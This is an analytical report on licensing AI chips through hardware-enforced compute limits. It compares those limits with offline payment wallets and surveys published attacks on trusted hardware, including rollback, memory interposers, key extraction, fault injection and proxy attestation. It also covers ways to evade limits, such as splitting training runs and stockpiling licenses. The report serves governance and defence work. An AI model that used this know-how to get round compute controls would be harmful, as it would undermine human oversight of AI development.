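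New hardware would take longer. Ansari cites the CNAS report's estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, followed by another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. *Technical Options* estimates that adding a guarantee processor to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work.

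## Does the payment guarantee carry over to a limit on computing?

The payment protocols guarantee that offline wallets never contain more money than the issuer put in, provided that the hardware protections hold. Part of that guarantee carries over to chips. Loading a license onto a chip closely resembles loading money into a wallet, and a chip can't do more work than its licenses allow if its meter counts correctly and it stops when the licenses run out. Payments don't need these two assumptions. The guarantee also applies to each chip separately, whereas a large training run uses thousands.

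### Loading a license

The table compares a deposit in the Visa payment design with a license in Petrie's firmware design.

| | Deposit into a wallet | License for a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs it | The wallet provider | The regulator |
| What it adds | Euros | Clock cycles |
| Which device can load it | The wallet whose key the message contains | The chip whose device ID the license contains |
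| Why it works only once | Its index must be exactly one above the last | Its ID must be higher than any the chip has used |
| What the issuer subtracts | The same amount from the owner's online account | Nothing |

Only the last row differs much. A deposit moves money that the owner already has, so the server can't load more than the account contains. A license creates new allowance, and no account limits how much a regulator can create. In this respect, issuing a license is more like issuing new money in Fathi and Rahimi's protocol, where only a holder of the issuer's credential can add money to the system.

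### Using the allowance

The comparison fails at the point of spending. When a customer pays a bookseller, the bookseller's device checks the payment, and the bookseller has good reason to refuse a bad one. A chip runs its owner's program on its own circuits while the meter reduces the allowance. No other device receives anything, and nobody with an opposing interest checks the subtraction.

A chip license is simpler than a payment because allowance can't move from one chip to another. The chip therefore doesn't need the requests, receipts and pending records that protect a transfer against lost messages.

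A limit on computing also lacks a protection that payments get almost automatically. A wallet's protected program holds the signing key and signs a payment only after subtracting the money. Without that signature, the owner has nothing that a shop would accept. A chip's owner wants the results of the computation, and the arithmetic circuits would produce them whether or not anything counted the work. The designer therefore has to add a meter to count the work and a mechanism to stop the circuits.

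Petrie's later design, with thousands of security blocks, comes closer to the wallet, because the computation fails if a block stops. Petrie notes that an owner might try to compute using only the parts of a chip that no block controls. As a defence, Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to make sure that every path for data or computation passes through several blocks.

### The limit on one chip

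For a single chip, let

- L be the total of all the licenses that the regulator has issued for it
- U be the amount it has used since licensing began
- A be the allowance it has left.

If the assumptions hold, then at every moment

U + A ≤ L.

At the start, all three are zero. When the regulator signs a license, L rises. When the chip loads that license, A rises by the same amount, and each license can be loaded only once. Computing moves units from A to U, which leaves their sum unchanged. If a power cut erases the allowance, A falls and so does the sum. A + U therefore never exceeds L. The chip halts when A reaches zero, so A is never negative and U can never exceed L.

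The payment protocol has a similar inequality: the total balance of all the wallets never exceeds what the issuer put in. In both cases, a failure can destroy value but not create it. The chip's limit is stricter in one way, because money can be spent again by whoever receives it. The same 50 euros can pay for a book, then the bookseller's lunch, then the cook's train ticket, so the payment inequality doesn't limit total spending. A chip uses up its allowance as it works, so L limits its use over its whole life.

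However, if the firmware compares the meter with the allowance only at intervals, the chip can slightly exceed its limit, by the amount of work it does between two checks.

| Assumption | Do payments need it? | What happens on a chip if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only the issuer has the signing key | Yes | Anyone with the key can write licenses |
| The protected program runs unaltered | Yes | The owner can remove the license check |
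| No rollback | Yes | A license works more than once |
| No cloning | Yes | One license works on several chips |
| The meter is honest | No | The chip does more work than it subtracts |
| The halt works | No | The chip keeps running with no allowance |

### The assumptions that payments share

A stolen signing key would defeat either system. To make theft harder, Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each license, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. The security-block design could also use different keys for different batches of chips, so one stolen key wouldn't unlock them all.

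Rollback would let an owner reuse a license, just as it lets a wallet's owner spend an old balance again. Licenses issued in reply to a nonce avoid this problem, as long as the chip never generates the same nonce twice.

Cloning does less damage to chip licensing than to payments. If someone copies a wallet's key and balance to a laptop, the laptop can make payments for as long as shops accept them. Copying a chip's identity could make one license work on several chips, but it doesn't create any computing power, so the owner must already have those chips.

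Unlike a broken wallet, which can double-spend without limit, a broken chip can do only as much work as its circuits allow. At 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, a single chip would take 317 years to perform 10^25 operations, so anyone who wanted to train a large model without licenses would have to unlock thousands of chips. Petrie therefore considers it most important to prevent attacks that are easy to repeat on thousands of chips, and worries less about those that need delicate work on each one.

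### The meter

When a customer and a bookseller agree on a price of 20 euros, the wallet only has to subtract that number. A chip's meter first has to turn physical activity into a number. If it records only half of the activity, the chip can do twice the licensed work, even though every signature is valid and no counter has gone backwards.

Current AI chips have counters, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset them. A secure meter would reset only under approved conditions, such as when the chip loads a new license.

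A meter that keeps a lifetime total must also preserve it through power cuts. Flash memory is slow and wears out, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total at regular intervals, perhaps once an hour, and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest value if the power fails. For quantities that rise slowly, the chip could do without the capacitor and round the total up each time it starts. If the rounding covers any unsaved work, the total may overstate the owner's use but won't understate it, so the limit still holds.

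### The halt

A wallet enforces its limit by not signing, whereas a chip has to stop circuits that would otherwise keep working. There is little evidence about how well that would work against an owner trying to bypass the limit.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of slowing a chip, but only in simulation. They mainly wanted to restrain a misbehaving AI model, not to enforce a license. They simulated an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip, and restricted its L2 cache, a fast memory that holds data the chip is likely to need again soon.

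The effect depended heavily on the task. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the main calculation for reading a prompt by up to 80%, but had a negligible effect on the one for writing an answer. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed the writing calculation by 80% and barely affected the reading one. A rule that an unlicensed chip must slow to a certain percentage of its normal speed would therefore need to specify the task.

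The extra circuits needed to slow a chip would be tiny, and the chip's speed settled within 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a thousandth of a second. But Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware, so their results don't show whether a throttle would still work if the chip's owner tried to remove it.

### How many licenses a training run needs

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and gives the developer extra duties. Ansari notes that the EU relies on developers to report their own operation counts. Chip licenses could in principle provide an independent limit.

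On a chip with 1.7 billion cycles a second, Petrie's example license lasts 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. If the chip performs 10^15 operations a second, one license allows

588,000 × 10^15 ≈ 6 × 10^20 operations.

A run of 10^25 operations would therefore need about 17,000 licenses.

That assumes every chip works at its peak speed throughout. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the standard formula for work done:

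operations = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. At 40% utilization, the run would need about 43,000 licenses. The table shows the same run on clusters of different sizes.

| Chips | Time to perform 10^25 operations at 40% utilization | Licenses needed per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 43 |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 5 |
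| 43,000 | 6.7 days | 1 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 1, with more than half left over |

No chip in the table exceeds its own limit, so the licenses restrict the run only if the regulator limits how many it issues to the operator. With 100,000 chips, the operator would finish before any chip needed a second license, and a refusal to renew would come too late. With one-day licenses, the regulator would have two chances to refuse renewal before the run ended.

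A regulator could be certain of preventing the run only by keeping the operator below 17,000 licenses, in case the chips ran near their peak speed. But an operator with 17,000 licenses and 40% utilization could perform only 4 × 10^24 operations, so an honest operator would lose more than half of the computing the threshold was meant to permit.

The first row also shows a weakness in letting unlicensed chips keep 1% of their speed, as the RAND proposal would. If the throttle slowed all tasks equally, 100,000 unlicensed chips could complete the run in 289 days, and their total use would have no upper limit.

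### Adding up many chips

The limits on individual chips add up to a limit on any group of them. To use the group limit, the regulator must know which chips belong to the group.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that a developer could get around limits on individual chips or devices by splitting a large training run into many smaller ones. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. In theory, its developers could have disguised the training as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations. Under the same assumptions as before, each job would need only 43 licenses.

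A large run wouldn't show up in the worldwide total either. If all 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten mention were as fast as the chip in the example and needed a license every 6.8 days, a run of 10^25 operations would use about 0.2% of the licenses issued in one round.

So the regulator needs records of who controls each chip and who is using it. Avellar and Grunewald discuss the same problem in cloud computing, where a customer could divide its work among several providers. They suggest that providers share information about suspicious patterns, as banks do to detect fraud. The guarantee processors in the FlexHEG design would address the problem more directly by passing a log of past work from chip to chip, but this works only if all the chips have such processors.

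Chips without a license check are another gap, because they can contribute to a run without using a license. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that every group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. In their analysis, a lower compute threshold makes hidden chips harder to find, because a smaller site is enough to break the rule. It doesn't in itself make known chips harder to monitor, since each is monitored individually. They report that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. According to the table, a site of that size could complete the example run in a month.

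### Saving licenses for later

The limit on total use doesn't restrict when the chips are used. Suppose an operator with 10,000 chips receives 52 licenses a year for each chip but uses only half of them. After a year, it has 260,000 unused licenses, enough for six runs of 10^25 operations each at 40% utilization. If the regulator then refused to issue any more, the chips could keep running for almost six months.

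An operator could save licenses like this without breaking any rule, perhaps because business was slow. Petrie recommends attestation of past use, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a clock to the chip so that licenses can expire on a set date. This would also require assuming that the clock keeps correct time, and the owner might try to slow it by changing the temperature or interfering with its power supply.

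An owner can't store licenses issued in reply to a nonce, but in the security-block design each new license adds to the existing allowance. An idle chip could therefore build up a large allowance if the regulator kept approving its requests, although a power cut would erase all of it.

Saving up an allowance and using it all at once is less of a concern for payment systems. Someone who saves 500 euros and spends it all in one day hasn't harmed the system. For AI training, such concentrated use is the main danger, because one large run may be harmful even if a thousand small jobs with the same total computation are not.

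### What a clock cycle measures

The payment system limits euros directly, but clock cycles are only a substitute for what an AI regulator cares about, which is roughly how capable a model someone can build. A chip can't give evidence about something it hasn't measured. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, argues that a computing budget must use a unit that hardware can meter, such as operations or running time.

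Clock cycles measure how long a chip has been in use, but not how much useful work it has done. The chip in the example performs about 588,000 operations per cycle at peak speed, but may perform none while waiting for data. A newer chip might perform several times as many operations per cycle, so a license for the same number of cycles would allow much more work.

Counting cycles still gives an upper limit on operations, as long as the regulator knows the most operations each chip model can do per cycle. But the limit is loose, because a cycle spent waiting counts the same as one spent on useful work.

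Counting operations directly would be more precise but would need a more complicated meter, and each choice of what to count leaves something out. O'Gara and colleagues list several possibilities from the RAND paper. A count of floating-point operations would capture high-accuracy matrix multiplication but could miss fast, lower-accuracy multiplication, which might use the chip's integer circuits. Meters on the links between chips would miss a job that fits on one chip.

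Even an exact count of operations would be an imperfect guide to risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that experts regularly revise the threshold, using tests of how well new models perform relative to the computing they took.

Developers can also start from an existing model. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which is further training of a model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original computing. For a model that took 10^25 operations, that would be fewer than about 430 licenses. In distillation, a large model helps to train a smaller one. A developer could train a large model in secret, never release it, and report only the smaller one. Chip licenses would work better than self-reporting here, because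 training the secret model would also use up licenses. They wouldn't help if the developer started from a large model that someone else had published.

The limit also does not depend on what the computing is for. The same license can cover a weather forecast or training a model to design weapons. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need unusually large amounts of computing. A determined group might get enough from domestic or smuggled chips. A limit on quantity is better suited to preventing very large training runs than small dangerous projects.

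### Is there a second line of defence?

Some payment systems, such as PayOff, can identify a cheat after the protected hardware has failed. Chip licensing has no equivalent. If a chip does twice its licensed work, its owner gets more results, but no payee has a separate record of the computing and no later deposit reveals the fraud.

Guarantee processors might provide a partial substitute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a plan in which each processor attaches a receipt to its chip's intermediate results. An auditor could then trace a finished model back to its random starting values and add up the operations that went into it. But a model trained on chips without these processors would have no receipts, and the auditor could treat their absence as suspicious only after learning that the model existed.

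Late detection also helps less with AI than with money. If someone double-spends 50 euros, the central bank can cover the loss and cancel the wallet. But an AI developer who breaks a limit ends up with a model that remains usable after the chips stop. Ansari notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall it.

Regulators could still collect attested usage reports before each renewal to check whether a chip's recorded work matched its licenses. But the figures would come from the same meter that the owner might have tampered with, so the attestation would prove only which chip sent the report and what software it was running.

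A regulator could compare the reports with the site's electricity use. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using power data to estimate a cloud customer's computing when there is no direct measurement. Running 10,000 H100s takes roughly 10 megawatts, so a site with that many chips that drew that much power while reporting them mostly idle would have to explain the difference. Ansari warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. That matters less for a license based on clock cycles, because it counts every kind of work.

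Inspectors could check for missing chips and signs of tampering. Petrie suggests that if a random inspection found chips missing, the regulator could stop issuing licenses for them. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive, and best kept for high-risk exports. Smugglers can also try to deceive inspectors. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme involved replacing the missing equipment with non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to confirm that the machines work, examine their labels and check the identities of the people showing them around.

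Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, works on a similar principle. This approach would help against a country or company that wanted to avoid being caught.

Short licenses also limit the damage if the meter and halt still work, because a chip whose owner refuses an inspection will stop once its remaining allowance runs out. Similarly, a PayOff wallet stops working after a deadline unless it synchronises with the central bank. Short licenses don't help if the meter or halt has failed, because the chip no longer needs a new license to keep running.

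The closest replacement for a payee would be separate equipment that the chip's owner doesn't control. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. One scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and build another data centre, checked by all sides, where they could analyse sensitive information without revealing it. A false reading from a chip's own meter might then conflict with a second record.

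All of these checks require the regulator to know where the chips are and have some access to them. The regulator would get no reports from smuggled chips and could not inspect them. Once their licenses ran out, the only remaining protection would be the chips' built-in meter and halt mechanism.

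## Where have rollback, side-channel and physical attacks broken these protections?

An offline wallet or a licensed chip can enforce its own limit only if it loads its latest records, keeps its private keys secret and runs its program correctly. Researchers have made each of these conditions fail on hardware anyone can buy. No working chip license exists yet, so the evidence comes from attacks on phones, payment software and cloud servers.

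### Old records that pass for new ones

A 2016 attack on the iPhone 5c's passcode limit is a simple example of rollback. The phone locks itself after too many wrong guesses, and Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge showed that it stores the count in ordinary flash memory. Restoring an earlier copy of that memory gave him the used guesses back, so he could try every four-digit passcode in less than two days. The attack required cheap parts and physical access to the memory chip, but he didn't have to break the phone's encryption.

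Apple has since moved the count of passcode attempts so that an attacker can't reset it by restoring an old copy. iPhones first released since autumn 2020 store the count and the maximum allowed in a separate secure storage chip. According to Apple's platform security guide, this chip raises the count before it checks the passcode, and erases the stored secret if the count exceeds the maximum. Cutting the power during a guess therefore doesn't restore the attempt. Memoir, the 2011 design by Parno and colleagues, updates its protected memory early for the same reason.

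A counter can also work correctly while the program relying on it has the wrong record of what was saved. In 2020, the storage company Western Digital disclosed a flaw in the standard protocol for replay-protected memory blocks, which many phones use. Without turning the counter back, an attacker with physical access could make the phone's trusted program treat a successful write as failed, or treat the block as holding one update when it held another. The damage depended on what each device stored in the block. A wallet would be more exposed than most devices because it needs an exact record of the last balance it saved. Since the flaw was in the protocol, device makers had to correct for it in their own trusted software.

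In cloud computing, the usual difficulty is that programs move between machines. Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues (2018), in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State*, studied this problem for programs protected by Intel's SGX. Each SGX counter belongs to one machine, and the existing methods for moving a program left its counters behind. The counter on the old machine would therefore still match the program's old saved file. Someone who controlled that machine's software could restart the program from that file while the moved copy ran elsewhere, and the two copies would then have different records of the same money.

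Alder and colleagues' example was Teechan, which lets two SGX programs pay each other in cryptocurrency. Teechan was safe on a single machine and would have become unsafe only if somebody had moved it in this way, so they were warning about a combination of technologies and hadn't broken a running service. Their solution uses an extra protected program on each machine to transfer the counters along with the data, and added negligible delay. A license that names one chip avoids the problem, as long as nobody later adds a way to transfer allowance.

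### Old data in working memory

A processor's working memory can also be rolled back while the machine is running. Early versions of SGX checked that encrypted memory hadn't been rolled back. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that TEEs lost this protection when they moved from personal computers to servers. Intel adopted a weaker form of encryption so that it could encrypt up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

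Battering RAM, an attack published in September 2025, exploited the gap. KU Leuven, where most of the team worked, describes a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory and costs less than 50 euros. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack lets an attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory, and it affects both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. A program's counter in that memory would be no better protected than the other data there. Keyfort's software counters are in working memory while the device is on, but Wilde and colleagues assume nobody can compromise the hardware.

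Intel and AMD both replied that their products were not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access. SecurityWeek reported that Intel also urged customers to physically secure their machines and pointed to an extra encryption feature on some of its processors. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw.

The same team had already published BadRAM, a cheaper attack that broke SEV-SNP's attestation, in 2024. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) puts the attack's cost at about $10 and reports that it needed access to a memory module only once. AMD responded with a check that runs when the machine starts. Attestation reports now show whether the check has run, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026). Battering RAM then showed that the underlying weakness remained.

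De Meulemeester and Wilke list two more fundamental remedies. One is stronger cryptography for memory, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned. The other is to put the memory in the same package as the processor, which limits the memory's size and makes it harder to upgrade.

Large AI chips already have built-in memory of this kind. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined the security features of NVIDIA's H100, whose main memory is inside the chip package. They say that opening the package to reach the memory is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The 50-euro circuit board is therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be to tamper with an H100's own memory, but much stronger evidence about the server processor next to the H100, which has ordinary memory modules.

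### Keys copied out of genuine hardware

A device signs its attestation reports with a private key that its manufacturer vouches for. A remote verifier can confirm that a report was signed with the right key, but not that the device itself signed it. Anyone who obtains the key can therefore use any computer to sign reports that pass every check. A stolen wallet key creates the same risk, because a merchant's phone can't distinguish the wallet from a laptop holding a copy of its key.

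Foreshadow, an attack published by academic researchers in 2018, extracted an SGX attestation key using only software. A side-channel attack recovers a secret from the indirect effects of a computation, and Foreshadow used traces that the processor left behind after running instructions too early. Intel responded by updating its microcode, the built-in code that controls how its processors carry out instructions. Ansari treats Foreshadow as one of a long series of SGX failures and takes the series as evidence that such protections are hard to make reliable in practice.

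Intel has no such remedy for the memory attacks of 2025. One of them, WireTap, targeted SGX on machines with DDR4 memory. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual reports in a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, that the WireTap researchers obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment. They then used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private, and received the secret value on which the network's privacy depends.

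TEE.fail extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory and to TDX, Intel's protection for entire virtual machines. The encryption on these machines always turns the same data at the same memory location into the same scrambled text, so someone watching the traffic can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. An earlier study had estimated that watching a memory connection would cost around $170,000, but TEE.fail did it for less than $1,000.

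Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from an Intel machine with all its security updates installed, which let them sign reports for computers with no protection. According to the *Physical integrity* post, one forged report contained meaningless measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors, despite a feature AMD had added to hide encrypted data from the machine's operator.

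Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) does too, so AMD plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair its memory encryption with a microcode update, so processors already in use will remain vulnerable.

### What happened to NVIDIA's attestation

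Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software with no TEE protection, although they hadn't extracted a key from an NVIDIA chip. Gu and colleagues found evidence that the H100 stores its permanent identity key in fuses that only one security processor on the chip can read. But the H100's protected mode also requires a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. Once Chuang's team could forge Intel's half of the evidence, they presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

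The NVIDIA signature was real, but it came from a chip that wasn't running the workload. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) call this kind of substitution a proxy attack. They say it is possible because attestation certifies what code is running but not where.

This matters for any plan that uses attestation to supervise chips. Petrie suggests that regulators check how much of a chip's earlier licenses has been used. That check would depend on the chip keeping a private key secret and on the report coming from the chip in question.

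### A version check defeated by software

AMD's server processors have a mechanism that should stop an owner from installing old firmware and passing it off as new. In earlier designs, every firmware version used the same attestation key. An attacker could install an old version with a known flaw, extract the key and use it to sign reports that falsely listed the latest version.

SEV-SNP gives each version a different key, which it derives from a secret number called the root seed. Versions have numbers from 0 to 255. In simplified form, firmware version *v* receives

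K(*v*) = the root seed, hashed 255 − *v* times.

Version 10 therefore receives the seed hashed 245 times, and version 11 receives it hashed 244 times. Anyone with the value for version 11 can hash it once more to get the value for version 10, but nobody can feasibly reverse a hash, so an attacker who breaks version 10 can't pretend to be running version 11. The root seed must stay secret, because anyone who had it could compute the value for every version.

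Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted that seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They didn't tamper with the hardware, but their attack assumes control of the server's software and the ability to change its stored firmware, which an untrusted cloud operator would have. They first ran their own code on AMD's security processor, using a flaw that AMD had announced in 2021 without technical details. They then found that AMD had protected the sensitive fuses against reading but not properly against writing, which let them recover the seed.

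The researchers reported the first flaw to AMD in January 2026 and the problem with the fuses in April. AMD acknowledged the first flaw, asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May, and published a security brief. An affected processor can now report any firmware version, regardless of which one it is running, so a verifier can't rely on that number.

Shen and Qin's result concerns server processors, and they claim nothing about AI chips. But it qualifies the usual argument for using fuses as a permanent record. Although a blown fuse can't be restored, the record is trustworthy only if the hardware also controls who can blow the remaining fuses.

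### What a license check has to lose

Petrie's main security block stores only the regulator's public key, so it contains no private key for an attacker to copy.

| Device | Secret it stores | What a thief could do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet | Private payment key | Sign payments from any computer |
| Processor that produces attestations | Private attestation key | Sign reports that seem to come from genuine hardware |
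| License check with a public key | None | Check licenses, which anyone may do |

Attacks that read secrets, such as TEE.fail, therefore don't defeat this kind of check. Ansari warns that well-funded groups could use commercially available tools to read secrets from compact signature circuits by measuring their power use or electromagnetic emissions. This is a serious concern for circuits that create signatures, but it doesn't apply to Petrie's main design, which only verifies them.

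It does apply to the variants that Petrie suggests as a precaution against flaws in public-key cryptography. In some variants, each block would share a secret key with the regulator, and in others it would hold thousands of secret bits. Petrie proposes giving each block different secrets, so that reading one block's secrets wouldn't unlock the rest.

A chip that stores no secret, only a public key, can't sign anything. It can enforce a license, but it can't prove to a regulator how much work it has done or which firmware it runs. A regulator that wants such proof needs a chip with a private key, and the owner could gain something by extracting that key.

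### Faults that change the answer

A fault attack causes an error in a running chip, for example by briefly changing its voltage or aiming a laser at it. If the error comes at the right moment, it can make a failed license check pass, which has the same effect as a valid license. The attacker doesn't need to learn any secret, so storing only a public key on the chip doesn't prevent the attack.

Fault attacks matter more to a license check than side-channel leaks do. A wallet is vulnerable to both, and a copied key alone lets someone spend from it indefinitely.

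Researchers have attacked commercial processors by inducing faults. Shen and Qin describe earlier work that used precisely timed faults to bypass the signature checks on AMD's security processor at startup, so that it loaded malicious firmware. Petrie's firmware-based licensing begins with Secure Boot, a check of the same general kind. Some faults don't require physical access. Plundervolt, published in 2019, used a software control for the processor's voltage to cause errors inside SGX, and Intel responded with updates that disabled the control.

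Graphics processors are also vulnerable. *GPUBreach* (2026) is about gaining extra privileges on them through Rowhammer, a fault in which repeatedly accessing one part of memory changes bits in another.

Ansari thinks well-resourced groups could induce faults in license checks or allowance counters. Petrie proposes two defences besides the large number of blocks. The blocks could run their checks at random times, so that an attacker couldn't disrupt them all at once. Each block could also contain a fault detector that resets the block's allowance when triggered.

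Ansari doubts that all of these protections would fit into the 40,000 transistors Petrie allows for each block. Smart cards and payment terminals use a good deal of extra circuitry for such protection. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns the size of the blocks more than whether the approach can work. If the protection doubled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would still use only 1% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Fitting the blocks around the rest of the chip could be the harder problem.

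### Who keeps the attacker away from the hardware?

When Intel and AMD call a physical attack "out of scope", they mean that customers should rely on something else to prevent it, which in cloud computing is usually the data centre's security. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP's users distrust whoever operates the software but trust whoever secures the building, even though the same cloud company normally does both. They think the memory attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out, because protection against them is much more expensive and the host can provide it in other ways.

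The *Physical integrity* post gives some support to this position. It describes large cloud data centres with armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, where several people would probably have to know about an attack. A cloud company caught tampering with its customers' machines could also lose much of its business.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues instead that these protections should withstand physical access, because a TEE is meant to separate whoever runs a chip from whoever controls the data on it.

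Schneier's standard is the relevant one for an offline wallet or a licensed chip, because the owner controls the building, employs the guards and would benefit from the attack. An AI developer that removes a limit gets more computing, whereas a cloud company that tampers with a server risks losing customers. The vendors' position may be sensible for the products they sell, but it means those products offer no assurance when an untrusted operator has the hardware to itself, which is the situation O'Gara and colleagues warned about.

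Designs for checking AI systems often inherit the same exclusion. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses attestation to prove properties of large generative models, assumes that the H100's hardware is trustworthy and excludes attacks on memory connections and the physical swapping of GPUs. These assumptions may be adequate for a company renting computers from a reputable cloud provider, but an inspector couldn't rely on them when checking a country that owned the data centre.

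Most of the repairs proposed since 2025 try to prove that a machine is in a safe place. Rezabek and colleagues tie a TEE's attestation to a second one from a security chip that the cloud provider vouches for. They expect the provider not to mount an attack because the harm to its reputation would outweigh the gain. Intel has published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, but according to the *Physical integrity* post, the tools for it haven't been released.

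These schemes could help a regulator if an independent company ran the data centre. They add little when the operator is also the one being limited, because its signature would only be its own promise that it hadn't tampered with its machines.

### Redundancy, tamper response and tamper evidence

Anyone proposing protections for AI chips has to treat the chips' owner as a possible attacker, and so has to specify how much physical protection is enough. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a government that attacks its own chips openly is a more ambitious goal.

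Petrie's answer is redundancy, because the attacker would have to get past thousands of blocks on each chip. Suppose that a fault got past any one block 99% of the time, which is far more reliable than such attacks usually are, and that the blocks failed independently. The chance of getting past 1,000 blocks at once would be

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. The calculation fails if the blocks share a flaw, because an attacker who understood one of them would understand them all. Petrie's mixture of block designs would reduce that risk.

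The FlexHEG proposal relies on tamper response, in which a single sealed enclosure reacts to a break-in. Ansari considers one enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but also quotes the proposal's warnings that early versions may have to compromise on security and that reaching a high standard "could take several years".

In Ansari's analysis, the right standard of protection depends on who is attacking.

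| Attacker | Realistic methods | What protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding costs or reporting rules | Changing firmware, or exploiting mistakes in the license logic | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| A well-funded group outside government | Selected physical attacks, including faults and power measurements | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| A government | Editing circuits, or planting a backdoor during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

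The H100 already has some of what the first row requires, such as signed firmware. But RAND researchers cited by Ansari found that its security features don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

For governments, the standard is tamper evidence, which inspectors might find by examining a chip, cutting a sample open or checking the official register. This is more realistic than a chip that no government laboratory could defeat, but it depends on attacks leaving marks. KU Leuven reports that someone with access to a server's motherboard can carry out the Battering RAM attack "without leaving any trace", so inspecting the processor afterwards wouldn't reveal it.

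Tamper evidence therefore has to be designed into the equipment. A bare server with removable memory provides very little, but a sealed enclosure that recorded every opening could provide it. This makes Ansari's standard and FlexHEG's enclosure more complementary than they first appear.

### Breaking one chip or all of them

The price of attacking one chip can be misleading unless we know how much of the work an attacker must repeat for the next. Editing a chip's circuits requires a specialised laboratory, and the work has to be repeated for every chip. Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips, even for a government. The AMD attack also requires recovering a separate seed from each processor, but it should be much easier to repeat because it is done entirely in software.

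An attacker has to physically attack only one machine to steal an attestation key. Chuang and colleagues could use a single key to sign false reports for any number of computers. A manufacturer can limit the damage by cancelling the key if it learns of the theft.

A break does even more damage when devices share a secret. All the computers that check transactions on Secret Network hold the same master key, so Chuang and colleagues needed to break only one of them to expose the private data of the whole network. The network's cryptocurrency was worth $57 million at the time.

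A chip license that stores only a public key avoids that danger, but all chips of the same model still share one design. A mistake in the license logic or a backdoor added at the factory would be present in all of them. When the attacker is a government, Ansari considers such a backdoor a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips.

Petrie's defence is to audit the final design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare images of them with the plans. Sampling works well against widespread changes. If 1% of chips contained an alteration that inspectors could recognise, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. Comparing chips with the plans can't reveal a mistake in the plans themselves, because every chip would match them.

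## What happened when use was limited on other devices in their owners' hands?

Nobody has yet tried a chip license with a paying customer, but several industries have sold equipment that limits its own use on the customer's premises. The prepaid electricity meter is the closest to Offline Licensing. A household buys a code that adds units of electricity to the meter. The meter counts the units down as they are used, and a switch cuts the power when they run out. Intel and IBM have sold processors with locked features or spare capacity, and Nvidia tried to restrict one use of its graphics cards.

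### A 20-digit electricity token

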